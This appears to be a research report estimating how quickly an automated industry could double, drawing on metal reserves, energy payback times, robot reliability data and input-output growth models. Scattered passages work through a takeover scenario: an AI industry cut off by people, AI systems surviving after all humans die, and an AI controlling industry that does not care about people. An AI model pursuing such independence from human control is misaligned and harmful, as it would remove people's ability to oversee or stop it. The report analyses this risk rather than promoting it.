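Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper that people have ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Ore now contains about 0.5% copper, so each tonne of metal requires at least 200 tonnes of rock. Binder expects the ore in use to fall to about 0.37% copper in an economy twice as large and 0.15% in one ten times as large, when each tonne of metal would require about 670 tonnes of rock. He assumes that mining costs rise in proportion to the rock, but one study he cites found a gentler increase, so his estimates may be somewhat pessimistic.

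These multipliers have little effect on growth despite their size, because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital. In Binder's model, the higher cost of metals over the first several doublings lengthens a doubling time of about 321 days by roughly nine days. Oil and gas have a much larger effect.

The argument weakens as the economy grows. In rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary crystals instead of sitting in separate grains of ore, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably fails when the economy reaches around ten times its present size, which is a little over three doublings. A smaller AI industry would reach this point much later. One that started at a hundredth of the size of the world economy would have to double more than six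 times just to match it.

By then it could switch many uses to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors would be bulkier but still possible to build. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder likewise argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

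Binder's metal-by-metal estimates omit gold and silver, which are important in electronics. On one rough calculation, extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. But miners would need to use common rock only after exhausting the ores. An AI industry could also get much of the gold it needed for electrical contacts from jewellery and vaults, which hold most of the gold already mined. Silver is harder to obtain this way because industry already uses so much of it.

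### Delay or prevention

All these shortages would delay an industry that could still trade with people, but few of them would stop one that people had cut off. Such an industry could mine its own iron and aluminium if it held the land. It could use heavier motors if it had no dysprosium, and it could use robots with simpler joints while it built reducer factories.

Replacing advanced chips would be much harder. Before too many of their existing chips failed, AI systems without a supplier would have to reproduce EUV machines, which only ASML makes, or learn to run on chips they could make with older equipment. Their chances would be far better if they already controlled working fabs and had learned from the people who ran them.

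## The energy needed to copy industry

An industry that doubles in size needs about twice as much power, and power stations take energy to build. However capable its robots are, the industry can't expand faster than its existing power stations can supply the energy to build new ones. This limit depends on how much material a power system needs and how much energy it takes to make that material.

### Embodied energy

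Embodied energy is the energy that goes into making a material or product, and part of it is unavoidable. Most metals occur in ores, bound to oxygen or sulphur, and physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn ore into metal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) calculates this minimum for aluminium by comparing the starting material with the end product and assuming no losses, so the number of steps in between doesn't affect the result. The minimum for casting the finished metal is zero, because an ideal machine would recover all the energy it put in.

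| Metal | Thermodynamic minimum (megajoules per kg) | Typical energy today (megajoules per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 7 | 21 |
| Aluminium | 22 | 70 |
| Copper | Below zero | 37 |

Steelmakers used about 50 megajoules per kilogram of steel in the 1960s and 21 in 2024, according to *Energy use in the steel industry*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, worldsteel. The best plants now make iron with about twice the minimum energy required.

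Aluminium smelters use electricity to separate aluminium from oxygen. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* gives the minimum energy needed as 6.34 kilowatt-hours (about 23 megajoules) per kilogram, and reports that half the energy entering a smelter escapes as heat. The World Economic Forum puts the total for new aluminium at around 70 megajoules per kilogram. Figures like these can exaggerate the waste, because analysts often count the fuel burned to generate electricity instead of the electricity itself.

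**Copper.** Making copper takes energy overall, because crushing the large amounts of rock involved uses far more energy than the chemistry releases. The chemistry releases energy because most copper ore contains sulphur, and turning that sulphur into sulphuric acid gives off more energy than freeing the copper takes.

Better technology could reduce these figures, but probably not by much. *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni et al., 2013) examined whether industry could cut the energy it uses per kilogram of material by 75%, and found savings of only 50–56% even with cutting-edge technology and aggressive recycling. A fast-growing industry would save less, because it can't double its stock of metal by recycling what it already has. MIT News reports that the team saw this problem in fast-growing developing countries, which don't have enough scrap.

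The other way to save energy, which Gutowski and colleagues also recommend, is to use less material for the same job. For a power system, this matters far more.

### Why payback time limits growth

Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If this time is T years, the system's growth rate is at most 1/T per year, even if it uses all its output to build more of itself. It therefore needs at least about 0.69 × T years to double.

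Solar farms that deliver 100 megawatts on average and have an energy payback time of one year take 876 gigawatt-hours to build, as much energy as they produce in a year. If all their output goes into building new farms, capacity grows at a rate of 100 megawatts a year at first, and faster as the new farms start producing power. It doubles after a little over eight months and reaches about 270 megawatts after a year.

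That assumes nobody uses the electricity for anything else. If AI chips, robots and other users take 60% of it, the maximum growth rate falls to 0.4 a year and doubling takes at least 21 months. Free robots and free land would not raise this limit, because it depends only on energy.

### Growth with present methods

In June 2026, Binder extended his analysis of American input-output tables to energy. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work, that factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and that the economy drops equipment that only serves human workers. He calculated how long each sector would take to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, including the product that other industries use in the process.

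| Sector | Payback with present energy sources | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Energy production is the slowest sector to repay itself in both cases, but it matters much more in the second. With present energy sources, the economy would need at least seven months to double. That is much slower than a 41-day payback would allow, because an economy has to expand its oil wells, steel mills and machine shops together, so it grows more slowly than any one of them could alone. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise only to about 1.5 a year, and doubling would still take at least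 five and a half months, with machine tools and steel among the main limits. A cheap new energy source, such as fusion, would therefore speed up growth only modestly.

With solar electricity, the doubling time rises to about 17 months. Electricity is the main obstacle in this case, since its energy payback time alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. This is because of how people build solar farms. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and most of their mass is there to help them survive decades outdoors.

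### Running out of oil

An automated economy could start on fossil fuels and grow at the faster rate for a while. Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into the buildings, machines and other capital that exist today. Duplicating that capital would take another 500 billion barrels, plus what the economy burned in the meantime, for a total of 700–1,000 billion.

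One doubling is therefore feasible, though it would use up much of the cheaper oil. An economy five times as large would need 2,500–3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains. Oil shale might add 1,000–1,500 billion barrels at high cost, but an economy of that size would still be at the limit of what is possible.

These estimates assume that the economy keeps using oil as it does now, but it could make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas, as companies already do commercially. People have used only about 16% of the recoverable gas, and there is enough coal for many doublings. Burning coal would badly damage the climate long before the coal ran out. An AI system that controlled the industry and didn't care about people would still have some reasons to avoid extreme heat and flooding, but they might not be enough to make it give up coal.

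In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects that, at today's production costs, an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. This is somewhat slower than the 17 months above, probably because the June model leaves out equipment that serves human workers. Switching to electricity would raise electricity demand by only about 42% in Binder's model, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines.

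Some industries can't simply switch from fuel to electricity. In a blast furnace, coal supplies heat and also removes oxygen from iron ore, so steelmakers who stop using coal need another substance, such as hydrogen, to remove the oxygen. worldsteel reports that coal provides 70–80% of the energy in blast-furnace steelmaking. Renewable sources supplied less than 2% of all the energy its members used in 2024.

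Growth would also start slowly, because all these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation begins, and another two years to double again.

### A power system designed to multiply

In his June analysis, Binder also considers how short the payback time could become if engineers designed a solar power system to reproduce as fast as possible. Panels in an industry that doubles every few months don't have to last 25 years, so he designs everything to last one year.

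The resulting solar panel looks like the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil. Machines unroll a thin polymer film across the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared. A square metre of the film weighs about 100 grams.

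At a sunny site, the film alone would take about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules. That square metre receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over the day and night. Binder assumes that it converts 25% of this into electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts to produce the 4.1 megajoules.

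A film with no cables isn't much use. Binder adds converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line:

| Part of the system | Contribution to payback time |
|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days |
| **Total** | **10.4 days** |

Most of the energy goes into moving the electricity, so an industry that built its factories next to its solar fields could make back the energy in about four days. If producing each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the 1,000-kilometre system would make back its energy in about three days. Nobody could build such a system, but the design is already within a factor of about three of that physical limit.

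Small errors in the energy figures for materials make little difference to the payback time. For example, Binder assumes that steel takes 13 megajoules per kilogram to make, well below worldsteel's average of 21. Using the higher figure for the steel towers would lengthen the payback time by only about a day.

### Counting the factories

The 10-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, wire mills and battery plants. That energy hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, where it is spread over decades of a factory's output, but it matters more in a very fast-growing one, because most factories are new and have produced little so far.

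Binder estimates that an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, with an embodied energy of about 62 terajoules. The cell therefore takes about 16 days to make aluminium with as much embodied energy as went into building the cell. If the industry doubled every 13 days, the average cell would be about 19 days old, so including the energy used to build the cells would nearly double the energy needed per kilogram of aluminium.

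Binder makes this calculation for 36 processes and adds the results. Faster growth makes factories newer on average, and this raises the payback time, so he has to solve for both together. If *g* is the growth rate per day, the maximum satisfies:

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

Here 10.4 is the payback time in days without factories, and the term with 154 accounts for factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

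Delays lengthen the doubling time further, because an industry must use energy for mining and smelting before the new panels produce any. With Binder's estimates of processing and construction times, the doubling time becomes 16 days. Across his four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, it stays between about ten days and a month, even with a 12-day wait at each link in the supply chain.

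The least convincing assumption is how fast robots could build the factories. Binder used an AI model's estimates of two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest. Builders today take about six months at best for a large factory. Assuming six months for every plant raises the doubling time from 16 days to about 33. Also assuming that factories require as much capital as today's raises it to roughly two months. This is still much shorter than the 17 months for a present-day solar economy, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on extraordinary construction speeds.

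It does depend on technology that nobody has used at scale:

- **Perovskite tandem cells.** The best two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Binder's 25% for a whole panel is at the top of the 22–25% he expects after losses, and the thin film would have to survive a year of sun, rain and wind.
- **Iron-air batteries.** These store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. The materials are almost free, but Binder expects the batteries to return only about 55% of the electricity put into them. Researchers have tested the catalyst he chose for hundreds of hours, whereas it would need to last a year. A simpler catalyst would lower the efficiency to about 50%, so this matters less than the panels do.

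Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. But the energy is spread over many parts, so if one failed, the payback time would probably lengthen without making the design unworkable. The result also covers only energy. Chips and robots might take much longer to multiply, and an industry short of either could not use power that doubled every two weeks.

### Materials and sunlight

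The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. At 40 watts per square metre, matching that would take about 450,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Sweden. Binder's figures for the mass of each element imply that known reserves would run out at these levels:

| Element | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power supply that would use them up |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
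| Iodine | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |

Caesium would run short first, before energy use had doubled twice from today's level. Only the perovskite layers use it, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. Iodine is less of a problem because seawater contains plenty, although extracting it would cost more.

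The short life of the panels makes the caesium problem worse than the table shows. An 18-terawatt system contains about 60,000 tonnes of caesium and wears out in a year. Without recycling, it would use up the known reserves in little more than three years, even if it never grew. The industry would have to collect hundreds of thousands of square kilometres of worn-out film each year and recover nearly all the caesium from it. Binder's payback estimate doesn't appear to include this work.

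Binder is more optimistic about copper than the figures in his table suggest. He expects it to run short only once solar fields cover most of the world's land and supply about 6,000 terawatts. That much solar would take over 5 billion tonnes of copper, more than five times known reserves, so his expectation depends on undiscovered deposits or on replacing copper with aluminium.

According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), exponential growth on solar power ends when demand equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 174,000 terawatts. An industry starting from 18 terawatts would reach this limit after about 13 doublings, but it would cover all the land after eight or nine. Even at one doubling a year, solar growth on land would end within a decade.

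### Power for bare survival

If every human died, AI systems would need far less power than this just to keep themselves running. The amount would depend on how many chips and robots they kept.

An AI chip in a server draws about 1.5 kilowatts, and Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt. The total in megawatts is therefore:

(1.5 × chips + robots) / 1,000

| Chips | Robots | Power needed |
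|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0035 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 megawatts |
| 270,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts |

The last row uses Binder's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server could control about 30 robots. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra says a reasonably large AI civilisation would need "millions of bodies", so 1,400 megawatts is near the low end of what it would use, but that is only about as much as one large nuclear reactor produces.

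The biggest uncertainty is again how much computing a robot needs. Some people expect each robot to need as many as 10,000 advanced chips, which would draw 15 megawatts. A thousand robots would then need 15,000 megawatts, more than a small group of AI systems could get from a few solar farms.

If Binder's estimate is closer to the truth, powering the 2.5-megawatt base looks manageable. Ordinary solar panels covering about eight hectares at a sunny site could supply it, with some extra to charge batteries. Running through a 14-hour night would take 35 megawatt-hours of storage. The base could instead shut down after dark, as the NASA team's lunar factory would have done.

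Maintaining the power supply would also take little energy. If panels last 25 years and generate the energy used to make them in one year, replacing them as they wear out takes only about 4% of their output, compared with 100% for the fastest possible growth. For the small base, this is an average of 0.1 megawatts. But making new panels requires factories, which use much more power than the base does. A single aluminium cell in Binder's design would draw about 1.4 megawatts, more than half of the base's supply. It would be better for the base to take spare panels from abandoned solar farms for as long as they lasted.

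Large power stations are harder to keep running. With most customers gone, fuel stocks could last much longer than usual, but a large steam plant can't run steadily at a few per cent of its capacity. A small base would probably do better with solar panels or small generators, which it could disconnect from a failing grid. Inverters, which convert a panel's output for use elsewhere, would probably fail first, because they usually wear out years before the panels do. Robots would have to find working spares, disconnect the old units safely and wire in the new ones.

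## Whether robots can do the work

To replace a failed inverter, a worker removes a cover, disconnects cables in a cramped space and wires in a new unit. Electricians do this routinely, but robots are much worse at jobs like this than at driving, lifting or cutting metal. An industry that copied itself without people would need all of these skills, as well as robots that last long enough to make their own replacements.

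### The jobs

Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car. That is good enough for much routine production, but not for work that varies. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) surveys autonomous robots, which perceive their surroundings and choose their own movements. It finds that these robots already do a lot of transport and inspection commercially, while most autonomous handling and assembly is still in the laboratory.

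The table combines their findings with the evidence from FANUC and the chip factories, and with jobs that Lee thinks still need people.

| Job | What machines already do | What people mostly still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks haul material continuously at remote mines | Repairs and awkward jobs at each site |
| Construction | Single steps, such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying | Most other work on a changing site |
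| Machining | Cut metal parts, unattended for long periods | Set up and repair the machines |
| Moving goods | Pick items, unload boxes and carry loads in warehouses | Deal with items the robots can't handle |
| Assembly | Weld and place parts at fixed positions | Fit flexible or varied parts, especially in tight spaces |
| Plant maintenance | Inspect boilers, cooling towers and pipes | Nearly all repairs |
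| Power and cable networks | Inspect power lines | Climb poles, replace cables and work in crawl spaces |
| Chip factories | Run most routine production | Maintain and repair the equipment |

Machines can inspect far more than they can repair. A drone can film a crack inside a boiler, but a person still has to fix it. An industry without people would need machines to make such repairs, which are hard to program in advance because breakdowns differ.

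The remaining jobs are also scattered. As Lee points out, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work its machines can't do, that person has to be in Chile. A robot doing that work would have to be there too, so an automated industry would need versatile robots at many sites.

People do some physical work by remote control. Binder notes that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that others have built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, because each machine still needed an operator. An AI system that could control the machines would remove the need for human operators.

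### Control or hardware?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not more useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their "brains", as she thinks it was for driverless cars. Binder says hardware is not the bottleneck at all. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He adds that engineers could redesign the work, for example by mounting a drill directly on a robot's arm so that it needs no fingers to pull the trigger.

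Lee objects that robots can't match the human hand, with its many touch sensors and precise movements, or the human body's endurance. A body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, so a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days is a poor substitute.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, makes the most detailed case about touch. He has built robots for decades, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, so he has both expertise and a commercial interest. He makes three main points:

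- **Sensing.** A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long.
- **Training data.** AI learned to recognise speech and images from recordings, but nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch. Several companies train humanoids on videos, which leave out the forces involved.
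- **Durability.** Nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

The match demonstration supports Binder's view almost as much as Brooks's. The woman did light the match, and taking half a minute instead of seven seconds might be acceptable for a robot that works 20 hours a day. But she had a lifetime of practice with normal touch and could still feel the rest of her hand.

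Brooks's second point is also partly about control, because better touch data would help AI systems learn to use existing robot hands. The clearest disagreement about hardware is therefore over how long robots last and how easy they are to repair.

A useful test is to have a person operate the robot remotely. If the person succeeds at a job where the AI fails, the hardware is good enough for that job and the problem is the AI's control. If both fail, the result is harder to interpret, because today's remote operators feel little of the force on the robot's hands.

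### Task success in 2026

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. It can control an entire humanoid, including its legs and fingers. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the robots still need to move faster, and presents human-level dexterity as a goal. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces DeepMind's success rates, which include these:

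| Task | Type of hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Insert a part precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 90% |
| Put together kits of varied tools | Two-fingered gripper | 79% |
| Pick something up from a shelf | Humanoid hand | 76% |
| Pick something up from the floor | Humanoid hand | 46% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
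| Use a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |

The same hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It can hold and turn a bulb, so the hard part is probably keeping the thread aligned, which better control or touch sensing might fix. The simple gripper did well on precise work, which fits Binder's view, but it was tested on different tasks from the hand.

DeepMind also came close to running the test with a human operator. Its planning model directed either a person operating a robot remotely or an AI model controlling the robot. The success rate was 74% with the person and 60% with the AI, so weaker control lowered it by 14 percentage points. But even with the person, 26% of attempts failed, and the scores don't show whether the planner, the operator or the robot caused those failures.

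Hardware is sometimes the limit. The American company Physical Intelligence tried a set of everyday tasks that another roboticist had proposed as especially hard for robots. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, after less than nine hours of training data for most tasks. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robots, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. A narrower gripper and a metal tool would largely remove these limits.

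Industrial work needs much higher success rates than these because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%. A robot can often retry a failed step, but only if it notices the mistake. Utomo reports that DeepMind's planner correctly judged how far a task had progressed 57% of the time.

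### Reliability at work

Robots do much better in jobs that companies have chosen because they suit robots. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that robots that pick goods or unload boxes in warehouses are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. They also describe a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate.

Other robots still need human help. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes a robot that packed customers' orders in a warehouse for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". If this is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra, which makes the robot, has a remote team that takes over when it needs help. When the remote staff solve a problem using the robot's own cameras and arms, they show that its hardware can do the job, so an AI system that could do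 the staff's work could replace them without new hardware.

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to cope with objects, places and tasks it hasn't trained on. Transfer has improved since their survey in February. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can do some tasks absent from its training data. The model also enabled a robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot. Parada reports that a smaller Gemini model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Both reports come from the developers, but they suggest robot control is improving quickly.

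Robots still have trouble with unplanned situations. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, relays a newsletter's account of six humanoids on a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November. Four finished the shift, one walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin, and one couldn't stock the shelves. Neither failure seems to have been caused by worn-out parts. In the same week, two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours with no reported malfunctions. This shows some endurance, but Xiaomi didn't say how many parts they sorted, so the test doesn't show whether they were productive.

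There is less evidence on how long humanoids last. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment in South Carolina, where humanoids placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts on welding fixtures in more than 1,250 hours of running time. The forearm, which has to fit motors and wiring into a small, hot space, failed most often. This supports Lee and Brooks, though Figure says it has since simplified the wrist electronics.

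Figure calls hardware failures "minimal" but doesn't say how many there were or how many robots shared the 1,250 hours, so readers can't calculate an average time between failures from its report. Its goals were for the robots to place parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but it doesn't say whether they met either goal.

BMW Group considers the deployment successful. Its next test, in Leipzig, uses a robot with a human-like upper body on wheels. The robot's tasks include assembling high-voltage batteries. According to Rivière and Denain, wheeled robots run for 10–20 hours per charge, compared with at most two hours for the best four-legged robots. Battery life matters little for a robot arm that can plug into a factory's power supply, but a robot that repairs remote power lines would need frequent charging or spare batteries.

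Overall, the results favour Cotra and Binder's explanation of why robots fail at particular tasks. They provide much less evidence against Lee's objection about wear and repair, because companies publish little about either.

### What driverless cars show

The best measurements of AI doing physical work come from driving. Waymo runs a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities. In its published safety analyses, the company found that its cars are involved in injury crashes far less often than human drivers are.

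Waymo's record shows that AI can do a dangerous physical job more safely than people. But driving doesn't require a sense of touch, and small errors in position rarely matter. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. So although Waymo's record is good evidence that developers can solve hard control problems, it is weak evidence about how well robots can handle objects.

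In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Failures like this can happen even when average performance is very good. If a fleet gave half a million rides a week and its cars mishandled one ride in a million, a failure would occur about every two weeks. An industry with millions of robots would also encounter rare situations constantly. Robots that run the same software may make the same mistake, so one fault could affect many factories at once.

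Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure for driverless cars. This rate is also more useful than the crash rate for judging whether robots can work without people, because a car that never crashes but sometimes needs a person's help still depends on people.

Driverless cars have also spread slowly. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk about a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich, and a 2012 freeway ride in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. By August 2026 Waymo was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars there. Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

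Some causes of this delay would not apply to an industry that AI systems ran for themselves, because it wouldn't need a city's permission or a profit on each ride. Mistakes would usually do less harm in an empty mine than on a busy street, so robots could start work while they were still unreliable and improve with practice. Physical Intelligence found that such practice more than doubled a robot's output on some of its hardest tasks and could halve its failures. But the robots would still have to learn to handle rare situations, and a mistake in a chemical plant or a chip factory could do a lot of damage.

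### How long a robot has to last

Reliability affects copying directly, because a robot that wears out before it has contributed one robot's worth of work can't sustain its own population. Suppose that making a robot takes H hours of work at human speed, including the work of producing its materials and parts. A robot runs for L hours before it wears out, works at a fraction *s* of human speed, and spends a fraction *f* of its time on making robots. The number of new robots it can contribute over its life is:

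R = (*f* × *s* × L) / H

If R is below 1, the population shrinks. If R is exactly 1, each robot just replaces itself.

An example from Binder gives a value for H. A $30,000 robot costs as much as 1,000 hours of work at $30 an hour. This is only a rough guide, since the price covers more than wages and many supply-chain workers earn less than $30 an hour. Most of the work comes before final assembly. Denain and Rivière's staffing estimates imply only 8–24 hours of factory labour per humanoid, if each employee works 2,000 hours a year.

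A robot that worked at human speed and did nothing but make robots would take 1,000 hours to replace itself, or six weeks of continuous work. Today's autonomous robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed and spent half its time on other jobs would need to last 8,000 hours to replace itself. That is 400 days at 20 hours a day, and more than six times the 1,250 hours of total running time that Figure reported at BMW. Figure retired those robots to make way for a new model, so they might have lasted longer.

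Repairs can make up for a robot's short life if they take little enough work. Lee imagines a robot that stops after a week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do 35 human-hours of work in that week. If it then had to be thrown away, it would have contributed less than 4% of the work needed to build a new robot, even if it had spent all its time on that. If other robots could make and fit a new motor with five human-hours of work, they would come out 30 ahead each week, but if the repair took 40, they would fall further behind with every breakdown.

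The condition applies to the average across all the robots, so an industry could still meet it with some fragile humanoids if sturdier arms and vehicles did most of the work. It would need humanoids, or other robots with capable hands, mainly for irregular jobs such as repairing the other machines.

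## How fast an automated industry could double

Researchers who estimate how fast an automated industry could double usually assume that machines already do all the work, and they often get a doubling time of about a year. They don't estimate when machines will be able to do all the work.

The assumption matters because a shortage of workers limits growth today, and a second factory adds little if there is no one to staff it. Binder notes that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make workers too, an industry could put nearly all its output into expansion. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate, but that automating research alone might not.

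### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

The most detailed estimates use input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. American statisticians now survey businesses every five years about what each industry buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

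John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a lecture on his 1937 model, explains the main rule, which is that no industry can use more of a good today than the economy produced yesterday. The calculation finds the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate. Von Neumann also proved that the growth rate in such an economy equals its interest rate, so leaving equipment idle or unfinished is very expensive when the economy is growing fast.

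In a simplified form, the calculation is:

x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

- **x** is a list of what each industry produces in a year.
- **A** gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car.
- **B** gives the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, such as the press that shapes the steel.
- **d** is the share of buildings and equipment that wears out each year.
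- **g** is the growth rate.

Everything the economy makes is therefore either used up in production, replaces worn-out equipment or adds new equipment. Nothing is left over for people.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, and a tenth of its machinery wears out each year:

| | Materials industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up per $1 of output | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machinery needed per $1 of yearly output | $1.50 | $0.50 |

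Call the yearly output of materials x₁ and that of machinery x₂. Each industry gives one equation:

- **Materials:** x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, so x₁ = 0.5x₂
- **Machinery:** x₂ = (g + 0.1)(1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) = (g + 0.1) × 1.25x₂

The second equation gives g + 0.1 = 0.8, so g is 0.7 a year. As a check, an economy that makes $100 of machinery and $50 of materials a year needs $125 of machinery. Of the $100 of new machinery, $12.50 replaces what wore out, and the other $87.50 expands the original $125 by 70%. With continuous reinvestment, the economy doubles in 0.69/0.7 years, or about 12 months.

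If materials were free, the machinery industry could grow at a rate of 1.9 a year. It grows much more slowly here because most new machinery has to go to the materials industry. If poorer ores doubled the amount of machinery the materials industry needed, the growth rate would fall to 0.4 a year and doubling would take about 21 months.

### Growth with American production methods

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using 2017 data. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means doubling in about ten and a half months. It assumes that plants run day and night, as they might in a national emergency, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Doubling would take about 15 months if plants kept today's hours, and between six and seven months if they never stopped.

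Binder then adds complications one at a time:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Industry must build robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to start work, and new buildings 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
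| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

**Robots and computing.** Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, doubling would take 18 months instead of ten and a half. In his August article, Binder says a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly, which seems to understate the effect. Such a rise is plausible, since Binder himself put the price of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an industry whose robots worked at a quarter of human speed would need four times as many.

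**Construction delays.** Delays hold back a fast-growing economy far more than they do today's. An industry that doubles every ten and a half months would double more than twice while steel sat in an unfinished building for two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. The six months in the table therefore corresponds to a building that takes about a year to finish. With an average delay of two years for buildings and none for equipment, the central estimate of the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which gives a doubling time of 17 months.

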